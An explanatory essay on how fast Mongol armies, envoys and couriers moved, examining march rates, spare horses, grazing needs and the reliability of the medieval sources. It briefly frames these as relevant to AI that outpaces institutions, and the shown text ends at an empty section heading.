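# How fast Mongol armies and messages moved, and what their speed implies for AI that acts faster than institutions

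## The Mongol campaigns and the kinds of speed involved

The Mongol Empire was the largest contiguous empire in history. Chinggis Khan founded it in 1206 on the grasslands north of China, and by 1279 his family ruled from the Pacific coast to the edge of eastern Europe. Most of its soldiers were mounted archers, and its armies had a reputation for arriving before the defenders had gathered. How fast those armies moved is a separate question from how often their speed decided the outcome. Both questions also apply to AI systems that act faster than the governments and companies meant to supervise them.

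### The conquests, 1206–1279

- **1206.** A kurultai, the assembly of Mongol princes and commanders that chose rulers and planned major campaigns, proclaimed a chief named Temüjin as Chinggis Khan.
- **1209–1215.** Chinggis made the Western Xia state in north-west China pay tribute. In 1211 he attacked the Jin dynasty of northern China, whose capital, Zhongdu (now Beijing), surrendered in May 1215.
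- **1219–1223.** He destroyed Khwarazm, an empire covering much of Central Asia and Iran. His generals Jebe and Subutai hunted its sultan, then rode on around the Caspian Sea and beat an army of Rus princes and steppe nomads at the river Kalka.
- **1227.** Chinggis died during a last war against Western Xia.
- **1229–1234.** His son Ögedei took the throne and finished the conquest of the Jin.
- **1236–1242.** Batu, a grandson of Chinggis, conquered the Volga region and the Rus principalities with Subutai as his senior general. Their armies defeated the Poles and the Hungarians in 1241, and withdrew the next year.
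- **1251–1258.** Möngke became Great Khan and sent his brother Hülegü to Iran. Hülegü took the castles of the Ismailis, a Shia sect, in 1256 and Baghdad in 1258.
- **1259–1260.** Möngke died. Khubilai, another brother, claimed the throne, the empire began to split, and an Egyptian army beat a Mongol force at Ain Jalut in Palestine.
- **1279.** Khubilai's forces destroyed the last of the Song dynasty in southern China.

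Möngke, Hülegü and Khubilai were sons of Tolui, the youngest son of Chinggis and his chief wife. Tolui's branch of the family took power from Ögedei's in 1251, and much of the surviving history comes from people who worked for Tolui's branch.

"Rapid conquest" describes some of these wars far better than others. The Jin held out for 23 years, and the Song fortress of Xiangyang alone took five years to fall, from 1268 to 1273.

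### An old bow and borrowed engineers

The case interests students of war because it is hard to explain by any weapon. The Mongol soldier's main weapon was the composite bow, a short bow made of wood, horn and sinew. Steppe peoples had used versions of it for two thousand years, and the Mongols' nomad enemies carried it too. The Mongols at first had very little to use against walls. When Chinggis besieged the Xia capital in 1209, his men had crude battering rams. They built dykes to divert the Yellow River into the city, but the dykes burst and flooded their own camp.

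The Mongols got better at sieges by employing foreigners. The historian Timothy May, in *The Chinggis Exchange*, describes them as largely dependent on Chinese and Muslim engineers. The best siege engine of the period, the counterweight trebuchet, could throw a 200-pound (90 kg) stone almost 330 yards (300 metres), about twice the range of the older kind, which men powered by pulling ropes. Europe and the Middle East had used it since the late twelfth century, but it reached China only in the 1270s, when Muslim engineers in Mongol service brought it to the siege of Xiangyang. Still, Pow (2012) reviewed several Mongol campaigns outside Europe and found that fortifications seriously hampered every attempt to subdue a settled population.

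Rumschlag (2018) disagrees, arguing that better equipment mattered as much as leadership or mobility. He compares the Mongols with the fifth-century Huns, who came from the same part of the world but did much less well against strong armies. Hun bows had bone plates at the tips to stiffen them and prevent warping, but the plates were heavy, and the energy that moved them on release never reached the arrow. Mongol bows had no such plates, so they shot faster, and Mongol riders had paired stirrups, which the Huns of Europe lacked. The evidence on bows is thin, since archaeologists have found only two complete Mongol bows from the period. The argument also explains why the Mongols outdid the Huns better than it explains why they beat their own contemporaries, because, as Rumschlag notes, these improvements had spread widely across the steppe by the thirteenth century.

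A clearer difference was in how the Mongols organised themselves. Chinggis grouped his men in tens, hundreds, thousands and tümens, which nominally had 10,000 men but often had fewer. Decimal units were an old steppe practice. Chinggis added harsher discipline, and he broke up the tribes he had defeated and, according to *Mongol Conquests (1200–1400)*, merged them into the new order. The papal envoy John of Plano Carpini, whose chapters on Mongol warfare De Re Militari reproduces in English, reported that the Mongols killed men who hung back while others in their ten advanced, as well as men who failed to rescue a captured comrade.

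The Mongols also relied on planning. Before an invasion, May writes, a kurultai appointed the generals, chose where separate forces would meet, and set a timetable, but let each general choose his own means. Military writers call the planning and movement of whole armies across a theatre of war the operational level, which lies between single battles and overall strategy. May thinks the Mongols had no equal at this level, or in strategy, until modern times. Scholars disagree about whether this kind of organisation is a technology. If it counts as one, the Mongols had a technological lead after all.

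### Four speeds

Popular accounts like to give the speed of the Mongols as one impressive number. The number may belong to any of four things.

**An army's march** lasted months, and the herds had to eat on the way. Averages ranged from about 4 miles (6 km) to perhaps 17 miles (27 km) a day. The lower figure, which includes halts, is J. M. Smith Jr.'s for Hülegü's army on its way to Baghdad, as cited in *«Тахиййат»*, a Russian volume of essays. The higher figure is for the army that reached the Volga in 1236.

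**A detachment's sprint** lasted days. A few riders with spare horses could go several times as fast as an army, until the animals needed rest and grass. One figure in circulation has a Mongolian horse covering 600 miles (970 km) in nine days. If that is right, it is evidence of how fast a sprint could be, but tells us almost nothing about the speed of an army with tens of thousands of animals to feed.

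**An envoy's journey** depended on the yam, the Mongol relay post, whose stations gave authorised travellers fresh horses, food and lodging. The same traveller rode the whole way, so his endurance limited his speed. In 1246 Carpini, a heavy man of about sixty, took about three and a half months to ride from Batu's camp on the Volga to the Great Khan's court in Mongolia.

**A courier relay** could change riders as well as horses, so no rider had to make the whole journey and the message could keep moving while riders rested. Marco Polo's claim of 200 miles (320 km) or more in a day applies only to couriers.

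The speed of a Mongol courier is a poor guide to the speed of a Mongol campaign. At a courier's pace, the journey from Mongolia to Hungary would take about three weeks. Batu's army set out in 1236 and reached Hungary in 1241, after fighting its way across Russia.

### Tempo and reaction time

An army's speed relative to the defender's matters more than its absolute speed. Reaction time is how long a defender needs to detect a threat, report it, decide what to do and put forces in place.

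Suppose raiders cross a frontier 200 miles (320 km) from a capital, and the border guards see them at once. A rider takes four days to bring the news, the king and his council argue for three days, and the troops need three more weeks to assemble and take up position. The reaction time is 28 days. The raiders march 15 miles (24 km) a day and arrive in about a fortnight, when the capital is only partly defended. If a walled town blocked the only road and held out for a month, the defenders would be in place first, even though both sides moved at the same speeds as before.

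Tempo is how fast one side acts and follows up its actions, compared with how fast the other can respond. If the raiders in this example attack a new town every ten days, they will have attacked two more by the time the response to the first attack is ready. The king's troops then go where the enemy was a month ago. A side can have the higher tempo without faster horses if its opponent takes a long time to decide.

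### Who wrote the sources, and for whom

Every figure for Mongol speed depends on a distance and a time, and both usually come from writers who were not trying to measure speed.

The fullest account from the Mongol side is the *Secret History of the Mongols*, an anonymous chronicle of Chinggis and Ögedei. A note at the end dates it to a "year of the mouse", which recurs every twelve years, so scholars have proposed 1228, 1240, 1252 and 1264, among others. Atwood (2007), in *The Date of the 'Secret History of the Mongols' Reconsidered*, argues for 1252, just after Möngke's coronation, and reads the book as a partisan work by someone involved in the politics of the new reign. He also shows that some of its dates are badly wrong. It dates Subutai's pursuit of the Merkits, a rival tribe, to 1205, while all the other sources point to 1217. It says Shigi Qutuqu became chief judge in 1206, though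 by its own account he was a baby in a cradle about ten years earlier. Dates like these are too unreliable for calculating march rates unless other sources confirm them. The book is also of limited help for the western campaigns because, as World History Encyclopedia's *The Secret History of the Mongols* points out, it is mainly about tribal affairs and China.

Juvaini (1226–1283), a Persian official in Mongol service, began his *History of the World-Conqueror* at Möngke's capital in 1252–53, apparently as an imperial commission. He joined Hülegü's staff in 1255 and witnessed part of Hülegü's campaign. The invasion of Khwarazm was over before he was born, so for that he relied on his father and other older informants. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Jahāngošā-ye Jovayni* describes a learned, unfinished book, written in snatches at night when the caravan halted and biased towards Tolui's branch of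 the family. Some modern critics think he flattered his masters, but Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Jovayni, ʿAlāʾ-al-Din* argues that they have mistaken the formal courtesy of Persian prose for servility.

Rashid al-Din, a physician who became vizier of Mongol Iran, produced his *Compendium of Chronicles* between 1300 and 1310 for two of Hülegü's descendants, Ghazan and Öljeitü. An envoy from Khubilai's dynasty in China gave him access to the Mongols' own record of their history, and his book is generally more detailed than Juvaini's. But it was an official history, and Ghazan himself dictated some of the material. Shimo, in *Ghazan Khan and the Ta'rikh-i Ghazani*, sees the project as an attempt to hold a failing state together by reminding the tribes of their old ties to the ruling house. Rashid al-Din also took a good deal from Juvaini, as Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Jāmeʿ al-Tawāriḵ* shows, so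 when the two agree on a date or a number, they may not be independent evidence.

The *Yuan Shi* is the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty. Scholars working for the Ming, who had just driven the Mongols out, compiled it in about a year, in 1369–70. Although late and hurried, it draws on the dynasty's own records, and historians use it to correct other sources, as Atwood does with the *Secret History*.

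Three Europeans left accounts of their travels. Pope Innocent IV sent Carpini, a Franciscan friar, in 1245 to learn about the Mongols' customs and intentions, according to Oregon State University's *The Mongol Empire*. Carpini expected another invasion and wanted Christian rulers to unite against it, which gave him a reason to make the Mongols sound formidable. He is useful on what he saw but can be very unreliable on what he only heard. The International Prester John Project quotes his story of a Christian king in India who met the Mongols with copper riders full of fire. William of Rubruck, another Franciscan, travelled from 1253 to 1255 and wrote his report for Louis IX of France. The older encyclopaedia article *Giovanni da Pian del Carpine* rates Rubruck well above Carpini for accuracy and scepticism. Marco Polo, a Venetian merchant's son, spent some seventeen years in Khubilai's China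 and told his story around 1298 to a writer of romances, for a general audience. He took credit for the siege engines at Xiangyang, but May notes that the city fell a few years before the Polos arrived.

Estimates of army size need the most care. *The Mongol Army*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2011, opens with a remark by the writer Grenard that historians of great captains soon treat a hundred thousand men as a minimum and then leap to a million. The Mongols encouraged exaggeration by lighting extra campfires, sitting dummies on spare horses and dragging branches to raise dust, so even an honest eyewitness could greatly overcount them. Adding up units is no more reliable. World History Encyclopedia gives Chinggis 98 units of a thousand and a guard of 10,000, which makes 108,000 men on paper, while one modern estimate of his real strength is 50,000 to 75,000. The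 difference matters for speed because the horses needed grass, and each soldier brought three to five of them, by May's figure. Overcounting an army by 10,000 men therefore adds at least 30,000 horses to the estimate.

Distances are usually modern reconstructions, since a chronicler might name a few stopping places but not the route between them. Even good books can get dates wrong. May puts the battle of the Kalka in 1224, a year later than most historians do. Juvaini has Hülegü's army setting out in October 1253, but Smith thinks Juvaini got the year wrong and dates the departure to autumn 1254. If Juvaini was right, the army averaged about 3 miles (5 km) a day to Baghdad rather than 4.

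## Spare horses and the daily march

A horse walks about four miles (6 km) in an hour. Hülegü's army averaged that distance per day on its way to Baghdad, and the fastest march by a Mongol army in the table below averaged only about four times as much. The weight of the riders and the time their horses needed to eat account for most of the gap between a horse's walking speed and the armies' daily progress.

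### Why each soldier needed several horses

Smith (2006), in *Hülegü Moves West*, works the problem out from the weight of the animal. A Mongolian pony stands about 50 inches (127 cm) high and weighs about 600 lb (270 kg). Smith takes 17% of body weight as a suitable load, a rule he found in a study of Alexander the Great's supply system:

600 lb × 0.17 = 102 lb (46 kg)

Most grown men weigh more than a Mongol pony should carry, even without a saddle and weapons. Smith (1998), in *Nomads on Ponies vs. Slaves on Horses*, reckons that a Mongol rider weighed perhaps 50% more than his pony should have carried, and that armour would have brought the load to twice the limit. The Mongols therefore overloaded each pony for a day and then rested it. Carpini reported that after riding a horse, they did not ride it again for three or four days. A man who takes a fresh horse every morning and rests each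 one for four days needs five horses, one to ride and four remounts to lead. Smith, in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, adds that the soldiers always took geldings, which are easier to handle than stallions or mares.

A man with five horses can't travel five times as far in a day as a man with one, because the spare horses, though riderless, still walk every mile, and all five have to eat. In Smith's timetable, an army covers 16 miles (26 km) a day by walking for four hours at 4 mph (6 km/h). The ponies graze for eight hours and sleep for eight, which leaves four hours for everything else. Trotting or galloping would cover the distance sooner but wear the ponies out. According to the *Secret History*, Chinggis made his men travel with bridles off and cruppers (straps that help hold the saddle in place) undone, which Smith takes as a way to stop the men from racing about.

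General Sir Garnet Wolseley's Victorian pocket-book for British officers gives nearly the same daily distance. Its figures, as copied in Land of Nod's *Animal Movement Rates the British Way* (2010), a post on a gaming blog, have a horse walking at 4 mph and covering 15 or 16 miles (24–26 km) in a working day. But Wolseley allowed a pack load of 250 to 400 lb (113–181 kg). Even the lighter load is 25% of the body weight of a 1,000 lb (450 kg) horse, so Smith's 17% may be too strict. In that case the Mongols could have managed with fewer spare horses than he thinks. The 16 miles would not change, because it depends on the hours in the day rather than the load.

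The evidence that each Mongol soldier had five horses is good for one campaign and patchy for the rest. Ghazan ordered five per man for his invasion of Syria in 1299. Peng Daya, a Song official who visited the Mongols in 1233, counted two or three per man and sometimes six or seven (quoted in Sverdrup's *The Mongol Conquests*, 2017). World History Encyclopedia's *Mongol Warfare* puts the number of spare horses as high as 16.

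The number of horses matters because Smith thinks an army with only three ponies per man might have managed about 9 miles (14 km) a day, roughly three-fifths of 16. His example of a three-horse army is the Crimean Tatars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who descended from the Mongols of the Golden Horde. They are an awkward example because one Tatar force moved at 20 miles (32 km) a day, and some Tatars changed horses five times a day. Smith concludes that these men must have had five horses each. That assumes the link between horses and speed that he is trying to establish, which makes the nine miles his least reliable figure.

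Reuven Amitai-Preiss, whose book on the Mongol wars with Egypt Smith reviewed in 1998, doubts that the ponies stayed so small. He suggests that the Mongols in the Middle East got bigger horses from the Bedouin and the Armenians. Smith replies that neither people had nearly enough horses for an army of 150,000, and that a big horse cannot eat enough grass in a day to stay fit for work. *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* quotes, for another purpose, a 1241 letter that gives Amitai-Preiss some support. In it, the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II told Henry III of England that the Mongols had recently acquired better horses. Some riders probably did have larger horses, but Smith's objection about numbers is hard to answer for the army as a whole.

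Spare horses also took men out of the fighting. Crimean Tatars tied theirs tail to tail to keep them in formation, but a herd on that scale still needed guards. Sverdrup thinks Mongol armies normally left about a third of their men behind to guard the camp and the spare horses. He cites a Jin commander's estimate that baggage occupied a third of a Mongol army of 30,000.

### March rates compared

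Smith checks his 16-mile figure against three campaigns by dividing the distance by the time. The table sets his results beside those for other armies and travellers. Its infantry figure is a rule of thumb from *New Acquisitions*, a post on the military history blog ACOUP. The post explains why men who can walk 24 miles (39 km) in eight hours seldom do so in a large army. Ten thousand men with their baggage fill about five miles (8 km) of road, so the last man waits two or three hours before he can set off, and the first man has to stop early so that the last can reach camp. The Roman figure is from *Appendix D*, a hobbyist's compilation of movement rates.

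| Who was moving | Miles (km) a day | How the figure was reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol army, Mongolia to the Volga, 1236 | 16.7 (27) | About 3,000 miles (4,800 km) in an assumed six months | Smith |
| Ghazan's army in Syria, 1299–1300 | 15.1 (24) | Average for the campaign | Smith |
| Army of the Mongol general Samuqa, northern China, 1216–17 | 14 (23) | Average for the campaign | Smith |
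| Hülegü's army, Mongolia to Baghdad, 1254–58 | 4 (6) | Average with all halts | Smith |
| Nomads migrating with their flocks | 2–3 (3–5) | Modern observation | Smith |
| Western merchants going to China, 14th century | 17 (27) | Average, mostly with horses and camels | Smith |
| Roman legion, standard march | 14 (23) | One marching day | *Appendix D* |
| Alexander the Great's armies | 13 (21) | Average | *«Тахиййат»* |
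| Large infantry armies | 8–12 (13–19) | One marching day | ACOUP |
| Ox-wagons without relays | 10 (16) | Five hours at 2 mph (3 km/h) | Smith |

Mongol armies outpaced others by less than their reputation suggests. At 15 miles (24 km) a day, a Mongol army would need 20 days to cover 300 miles (480 km). One of Alexander's armies would need 23 days, and an ox-drawn supply train 30. Merchants travelling to China moved as fast as the best Mongol armies. Unusually, an entire Mongol army could keep up that pace for months, because its horses lived on grass and it needed no fodder wagons.

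The figure for 1236 is the highest of the three and the least reliable. Smith knows that the army reached the Volga by autumn and assumes that it started in spring. He allows six months for the march, but the rate would be 14 miles (23 km) a day if it took seven and 20 (32 km) if it took five. His average of 16.7 miles is also slightly more than his own daily maximum, so the army would have had to march every day for half a year without a rest. And many of the men may not have come the whole way, since the western branches of the family had added local Turkic nomads to their armies. The rates of 14 and 15 for Samuqa and Ghazan are more reliable. Smith also says that a garrison 1,500 miles (2,400 km) from Aleppo was a hundred days away, but he calculated this from his rate of 15 miles a day, so it is not further evidence for that rate.

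### Hülegü's march to Baghdad, 1254–1258

Hülegü's march from Mongolia to Baghdad has the best stage-by-stage record of any Mongol march, and it was very slow. Smith puts the total distance at 4,947 miles (7,966 km), which took about 1,200 days.

| Stage | Dates | Miles (km) | Miles (km) a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mongolia to Almalyk | October 1254 – April 1255 (both assumed) | 1,675 (2,697) | 9.3 (15) |
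| Almalyk to Samarqand | Arrived September or early October 1255 | 772 (1,243) | Unknown |
| Samarqand to the river Oxus | November 1255 – 1 January 1256 | 200 (322) | 2.4–3.8 (4–6) |
| Oxus to Shiburghan | January 1256 | 70 (113) | 7 (11) |
| Shiburghan to Tun | Arrived by 4 May 1256 | 530 (853) | Unknown |
| Tun to Bistam | About 20 May – 2 September 1256 | 697 (1,123) | 6.6 (11) |
| Bistam to Maymun Diz | 2 September – 7 November 1256 | 400 (644) | 6 (10) |
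| Qazvin to Dinavar | March – 26 April 1257 | 254 (409) | About 8.5 (14) |
| Hamadan to Baghdad | 10 November 1257 – 22 January 1258 | 349 (563) | 4.8 (8) |

Hülegü's march was slow despite good preparation. Möngke sent envoys ahead to reserve all the pasture on the route from the Mongol capital, Qaraqorum, to the Oxus, and to have strong bridges built over the deep rivers and canals. He also requisitioned a measure of flour and a skin of wine for every soldier. Hülegü's men left their families and flocks behind, because sheep can sustain only 2 or 3 miles (3–5 km) a day if they are to feed properly. Smith thinks bringing the flocks might have doubled the length of the journey.

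Hülegü's army crossed Mongolia in winter, as Mongol armies often did, because snow on the steppe is usually thin enough for ponies to dig through to the grass. It then spent the whole summer of 1255 in the mountain pastures around Almalyk, near modern Almaty, fattening the ponies while the local regent gave banquets for Hülegü. He stayed nearly forty days at Samarqand, where, according to Rashid al-Din, there was "constant drinking". He stopped for another month at Kish, south of Samarqand, and crossed the Oxus on New Year's Day 1256. About ten days' march further on, at Shiburghan in northern Afghanistan, snow and hail forced the army to camp until spring.

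Hülegü halted several more times in Iran. He besieged and took the Ismaili town of Tun in May, feasted for a few days near Tus, and paused at Radkan to enjoy the scenery and some imported wine. He then spent a month at Ustuva, until the animals had eaten all the grass. In November he reached the castle of Maymun Diz at almost the same time as the other columns of his army, and the Ismaili leader surrendered 12 days later. After a winter near Qazvin, Hülegü set out for Baghdad in March 1257, got as far as Dinavar, turned back, and spent the summer moving back and forth between Tabriz and Hamadan. Smith attributes this delay to the heat of the Iraqi plain, which was dangerous for ponies. The army set out again in November and reached Baghdad on 22 January 1258. The caliph surrendered on 7 February.

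Hülegü used some of the feasts to gather men and provisions. The governors and vassal kings who came to Samarqand, Kish and Shiburghan had to supply both. He had left Mongolia with his own tümen, and a vanguard of 12,000 had gone ahead. By Bistam he had about five tümens, and at Baghdad perhaps fifteen. Smith gets these numbers by counting the commanders whom the Persian historians name and giving each a tümen. The numbers are rough, but the army clearly grew several times over on the way.

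Hülegü also brought a thousand households of Chinese siege specialists to break castles and city walls. They needed tools, ropes, naphtha for fire-weapons and the prefabricated parts of giant crossbows. A camel could carry 300 lb (136 kg) of this, while two oxen could pull 1,000 to 1,500 lb (450–680 kg) on a cart, so Smith thinks the equipment went by ox-wagon. That would have held the army to less than 10 miles (16 km) a day. He also guesses that Hülegü took three ponies per man to save grass, which would have meant about nine miles a day. The stage from Tun to Bistam rises to 9.3 miles (15 km) a day without the month at Ustuva. Both guesses fit that pace and the pace of the first winter, so we can't tell from the march rates which is right.

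Neither the wagons nor a shortage of ponies can explain an average of four miles a day. At 9.3 miles a day the whole journey would have taken about 530 days, so the army must have spent more than half of its 1,200 days doing something other than advancing. Smith estimates that the army covered 5 to 6 miles (8–10 km) a day when it was moving, but some of the stages behind that estimate include halts. For example, the stage from Samarqand to the Oxus includes the month at Kish. Excluding that month, the army averaged about 7 miles (11 km) a day on that stage.

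Smith acknowledges that much of this is reconstruction. He connected the recorded stopping places by plausible routes and took many of the distances from modern guidebooks, including Lonely Planet's for Mongolia and Central Asia. He considered sending Hülegü by the upper Irtysh, where Chinggis had gathered his army in 1219, but left that route out because his books gave no distances for it. He also assumes the October start and the April arrival at Almalyk, and he gives the pace of that first stage as 9.3 miles a day in one place and 7 to 8 (11–13 km) in another. For the stage from Qazvin to Dinavar he assumes 30 days and invites readers to "adjust to please". The overall average is more reliable than the figures for individual stages. If the true distance was 10% longer, the average would rise only from about 4.1 to 4.5 miles a day.

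### Sixty to a hundred miles a day

Some sources give much higher figures. World History Encyclopedia says Mongol cavalry could cover 60 to 75 miles (95–120 km) in a single day. ACOUP, though careful about infantry, gives the Mongols up to 60 miles a day over long periods without citing a source. Historia Scripta's *A Glimpse into the Past* gives 100 miles (160 km) in a day and connects the figure with the invasion of Hungary in 1241, but calls it extreme.

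None of these figures is believable as the march rate of an army. At a walk of 4 mph, 60 miles takes 15 hours and 100 miles takes 25. The ponies could trot, but they would still lose most of their grazing time, and they could not go without it for long. The campaign dates do not fit either. At 60 miles a day, the army of 1236 would have reached the Volga in 50 days. If it started in spring, it would have arrived in early summer, but it arrived in autumn.

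The most common mistake is to treat the Mongols' best day as their average. Tom Rocks Maths' *Maths on Tour Mongolia* (2024) sets a puzzle in which the Mongols, who "could travel up to 128 km a day" (80 miles), ride 10,956 km (6,808 miles) by road from Vladivostok to Vienna. At that speed the journey takes 86 days, but at the 15 miles a day of a Mongol army on campaign, it takes about 15 months.

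Courier speeds add to the confusion. *Mongol Horse* (Cambridge University Press, 2009) puts mounted messengers at up to 250 miles (400 km) a day, on good roads and in peacetime. Scouts may add to it too. They operated 35 to 70 miles (56–113 km) ahead of the main force, according to a Song account cited in *The Mongol Army*, but that is the distance between two bodies of troops, not a speed. Sverdrup also blames popular historians of what he calls the "Mongol supermen school". In his view, the school has neglected the original sources ever since it took shape between the world wars, when writers such as Basil Liddell Hart held the Mongols up as an example to unimaginative generals. He is criticizing accounts of whole campaigns, not daily distances in particular, but such writers would be unlikely to check an impressive daily figure closely.

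Small detachments sometimes sprinted. The best-known case is an advance force's ride to Pest in March 1241, which took a few days. The figure of 600 miles (970 km) in nine days for a Mongolian horse, if correct, averages 67 miles (108 km) a day. The Tatar force that made 20 miles a day was only a quarter faster than Smith's standard, and none of the Mongol armies whose marches he measured reached that speed.

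Carpini's rule about resting horses allows a rough estimate of how a sprint affected a rider's average speed. Suppose a rider with five ponies changes mounts through the day and rides each for 16 miles, covering 80 miles (129 km), well within the popular range. All five ponies have travelled the full 80 miles with little time to graze, and each has carried him, so he has no fresh mount for the morning. If he then gives them the usual four days off, his average over the five days falls back to 16 miles a day.

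## Grazing and food on campaign

Before railways, any animal that carried an army's food also ate some of it. In another ACOUP post, *Logistics, How Did They Do It, Part I*, Devereaux calculates that a mule carries about 290 lb (130 kg). Even with grass by the roadside, it needs 5 lb (2.25 kg) of barley a day, so it would eat its whole load in 57 days. Without grass it also needs hay, and the load would last only 20 days. A soldier carrying his weapons can also carry about ten days' food.

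Wagons extend an army's range, but each one adds less than the last. Devereaux cites a calculation for thirty infantrymen, who can march 120 miles (190 km) on the food they carry themselves. One wagon doubles that distance, six extend it to about 400 miles (640 km), and doubling it again would take more wagons than men. In practice, an army could carry about six weeks' food at most and had to find the rest on the way.

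Cavalry horses from farming countries were too big to live on grass alone and needed at least 10 lb (4.5 kg) of feed a day even where the grazing was good. Ten thousand of them would eat 45 large wagonloads a day, not counting feed for the horses that pulled the wagons.

Mongol ponies needed only grass, so the army did not have to haul feed by the wagonload. The ponies also ate snow when the streams froze, according to *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, and Frederick II had heard that they would make do with bark, leaves and roots. The limit on a Mongol army was therefore the grass within reach of each night's camp.

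### How much grass a tümen needed

A tümen at full strength would have 10,000 men and 50,000 ponies of 600 lb (270 kg) each. Smith allows each pony 9.33 lb (4.2 kg) of grass a day, weighed dry, which is just under 1.6% of its body weight. That is probably too little. *Feed intake, digestibility and passage kinetics in grazing horses* (Bachmann, Bochnia and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much six mares ate on a German pasture by measuring plant waxes in their dung. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 3.1% of body weight a day, depending on the wax, and the most plausible were 2.3 to 2.7%. At 2.5%, a Mongol pony would eat 15 lb (6.8 kg) a day. But the mares were twice the size of a Mongol pony and did no work, so the table below uses both figures.

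Smith assumes that pasture yields 534 lb of dry grass per acre per year (600 kg per hectare), which he considers typical of good land in Inner Asia. Modern measurements on ordinary steppe in Inner Mongolia are two to three times as high. *Phytolith‐occluded carbon sequestration potential in three major steppe types* gives 1,000 to 1,310 lb per acre (1,120–1,472 kg per hectare), and *Biomass and Its Allocation in Relation to Temperature, Precipitation, and Soil Nutrients* gives 1,450 lb (1,628 kg). Ponies trample or leave some of the grass, so Smith's figure is reasonable if they eat half of what grows or a little less. On desert steppe, the second study found only 254 lb per acre (285 kg per hectare), so ponies eating half would get 127 lb (142 kg).

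The last assumption is that the herders keep the ponies within 2 miles (3 km) of camp, which gives the ponies a circle of 12.6 square miles (33 km²) to graze.

| One tümen, 50,000 ponies | Smith's intake, good pasture | Higher intake, good pasture | Higher intake, desert steppe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grass per pony per day | 9.33 lb (4.2 kg) | 15 lb (6.8 kg) | 15 lb (6.8 kg) |
| Dry grass for the whole herd per day | 233 US tons (212 tonnes) | 375 US tons (340 tonnes) | 375 US tons (340 tonnes) |
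| Edible grass per acre (per hectare) | 534 lb (600 kg) | 534 lb (600 kg) | 127 lb (142 kg) |
| Pasture used up per day | 1.4 sq miles (3.5 km²) | 2.2 sq miles (5.7 km²) | 9.2 sq miles (24 km²) |
| Days until the circle is bare | 9 | 6 | 1.4 |

These numbers fit late summer or autumn, when the whole year's growth is standing. There would be less to eat in spring. How well modern yields fit the thirteenth century is also unclear. *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households* cites climate research that found Mongolia exceptionally wet from 1211 to 1225, but *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s* finds continuous dry conditions there and in Central Asia from 1218 to 1260.

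Still, a tümen that kept moving across ordinary steppe was unlikely to run out of grass. At 16 miles (26 km) a day, with each pony eating 15 lb, it used the equivalent of a strip about 240 yards (220 metres) wide along its route. It had trouble when it stopped or when other forces joined it. Five tümens in one camp would strip the two-mile circle in little more than a day. Grass eaten in autumn would not grow back until spring, so a second army on the same road would find little left.

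Hülegü's month at Ustuva in 1256, which ended when the grass ran out, provides a rough check on the method. He had about five tümens. With five ponies per man and 15 lb per pony, they would have needed some 330 square miles (850 km²) of good pasture, or about 200 (510 km²) with three ponies per man. The herds must have spread over a district 15 or 20 miles (24–32 km) across, which was safe enough with no enemy nearby.

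A Mongol army that stayed in one place to besiege a castle could not spread out so far, so it needed a supply train like any other army. At Maymun Diz that November, some of Hülegü's generals wanted to put off the attack because the horses were getting thin. They said fodder would have to come from as far away as Armenia and Kirman, in southern Iran. Smith shows from the Persian histories that officials were already preparing to requisition flour, fodder and pack animals from all over northern Iran.

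In farming country the Mongols could also feed their horses on other people's crops. Amitai-Preiss (2005), in *Mamluks and Mongols*, makes this objection to Smith's calculations for Syria. When the people of Aleppo fled in 1281, they left full granaries behind, and nothing stopped an invader from grazing his horses in the fields or on the local nomads' pastures. Smith agrees that Syria as a whole had plenty of feed. In 1949 it supported livestock equivalent to eight million sheep, while the 325,000 ponies of Ghazan's army in 1299 would count as only 1.6 million. But he argues that the army had to stay together in case the enemy counter-attacked, so it could use only the pasture within reach of one river, the Orontes. He puts that at 1,600 square miles (4,100 km²), enough for about six months, or less than four if each pony ate 15 lb a day.

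Water also limited where an army could camp. Smith allows 5 US gallons (19 litres) per pony per day, or 250,000 gallons (950,000 litres) for a tümen. Fresh spring grass can supply up to half of that, but dry summer grass supplies far less, and the ponies need more water in the heat.

### What the soldiers ate

A live pony was the easiest food for a Mongol army to transport. Smith calculates that a 600 lb animal yields 240 lb (109 kg) of meat, at 1,855 calories per pound, which would feed 200 men for a day. He thinks the army could live on horsemeat for about seven months if every man brought one extra pony to eat. That ration is small, about 2,200 calories per man per day. Devereaux says adult men need 2,000 to 3,200, with marching soldiers near the top of the range. At 3,000 calories, the extra ponies would last about five months, and they would add a fifth to the demand for grass until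 the soldiers ate them.

Milk is a less likely staple than popular accounts suggest. According to Cambridge University Press, the Mongols milked their horses as they travelled, but the soldiers rode geldings, so they would have needed to bring mares as well. The men knew how to milk mares, since Rubruck lists it among their jobs. But the Mongols thought it wrong to ride a mare for four months after she conceived, usually in June or July, so a milking herd could not easily double as remounts. Because mares carry their foals for about eleven months, they have most milk in summer, and many of the great campaigns took place in winter.

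Dried food kept better. World History Encyclopedia's *Food & Drink in the Mongol Empire* describes *qurut* (dried milk curds) and cheese that the Mongols cured in the wind and sun on top of their tents. The Mongols also hunted deer, antelope, wild boar and marmots. Hunting could do a lot to feed a small party, but 10,000 men would soon clear the game from around a camp.

Mongol armies took food, including horses, from the people they conquered. Smith thinks they probably ate most of the horses they captured. They also planned ahead. Ghazan's men brought six months' rations to Syria in 1299. At 3 lb (1.4 kg) a day, that would be about 540 lb (245 kg) of ordinary army food per man, more than four led ponies could comfortably carry. The army must have loaded some of it on other pack animals or brought it as livestock.

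The best-known story about Mongol rations is that the riders lived on their horses' blood. Marco Polo wrote that they could travel for ten days without cooked food by opening a horse's vein and drinking. By a rough calculation, a man who bled all five of his ponies could eat for two or three days. This assumes that a pony has about 20 litres (5 US gallons) of blood and can lose a tenth of it and keep working, and that a litre contains about 700 calories. One bleeding would then provide 1,400 calories, or about half a day's food. To feed himself properly for ten days, the rider would have to take more than two-fifths of each pony's blood, which would probably kill it.

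So the story is believable for a scout or messenger who could not stop and was prepared to go hungry, but bleeding ponies was not a practical way to feed an army. Killing a pony provides about 300 times as many calories as bleeding it once. Ten soldiers could live on one carcass for a fortnight if the meat stayed fresh, as it would in a Mongolian winter, and they would still have 49 of their 50 ponies.

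### Fattening in summer, marching in winter

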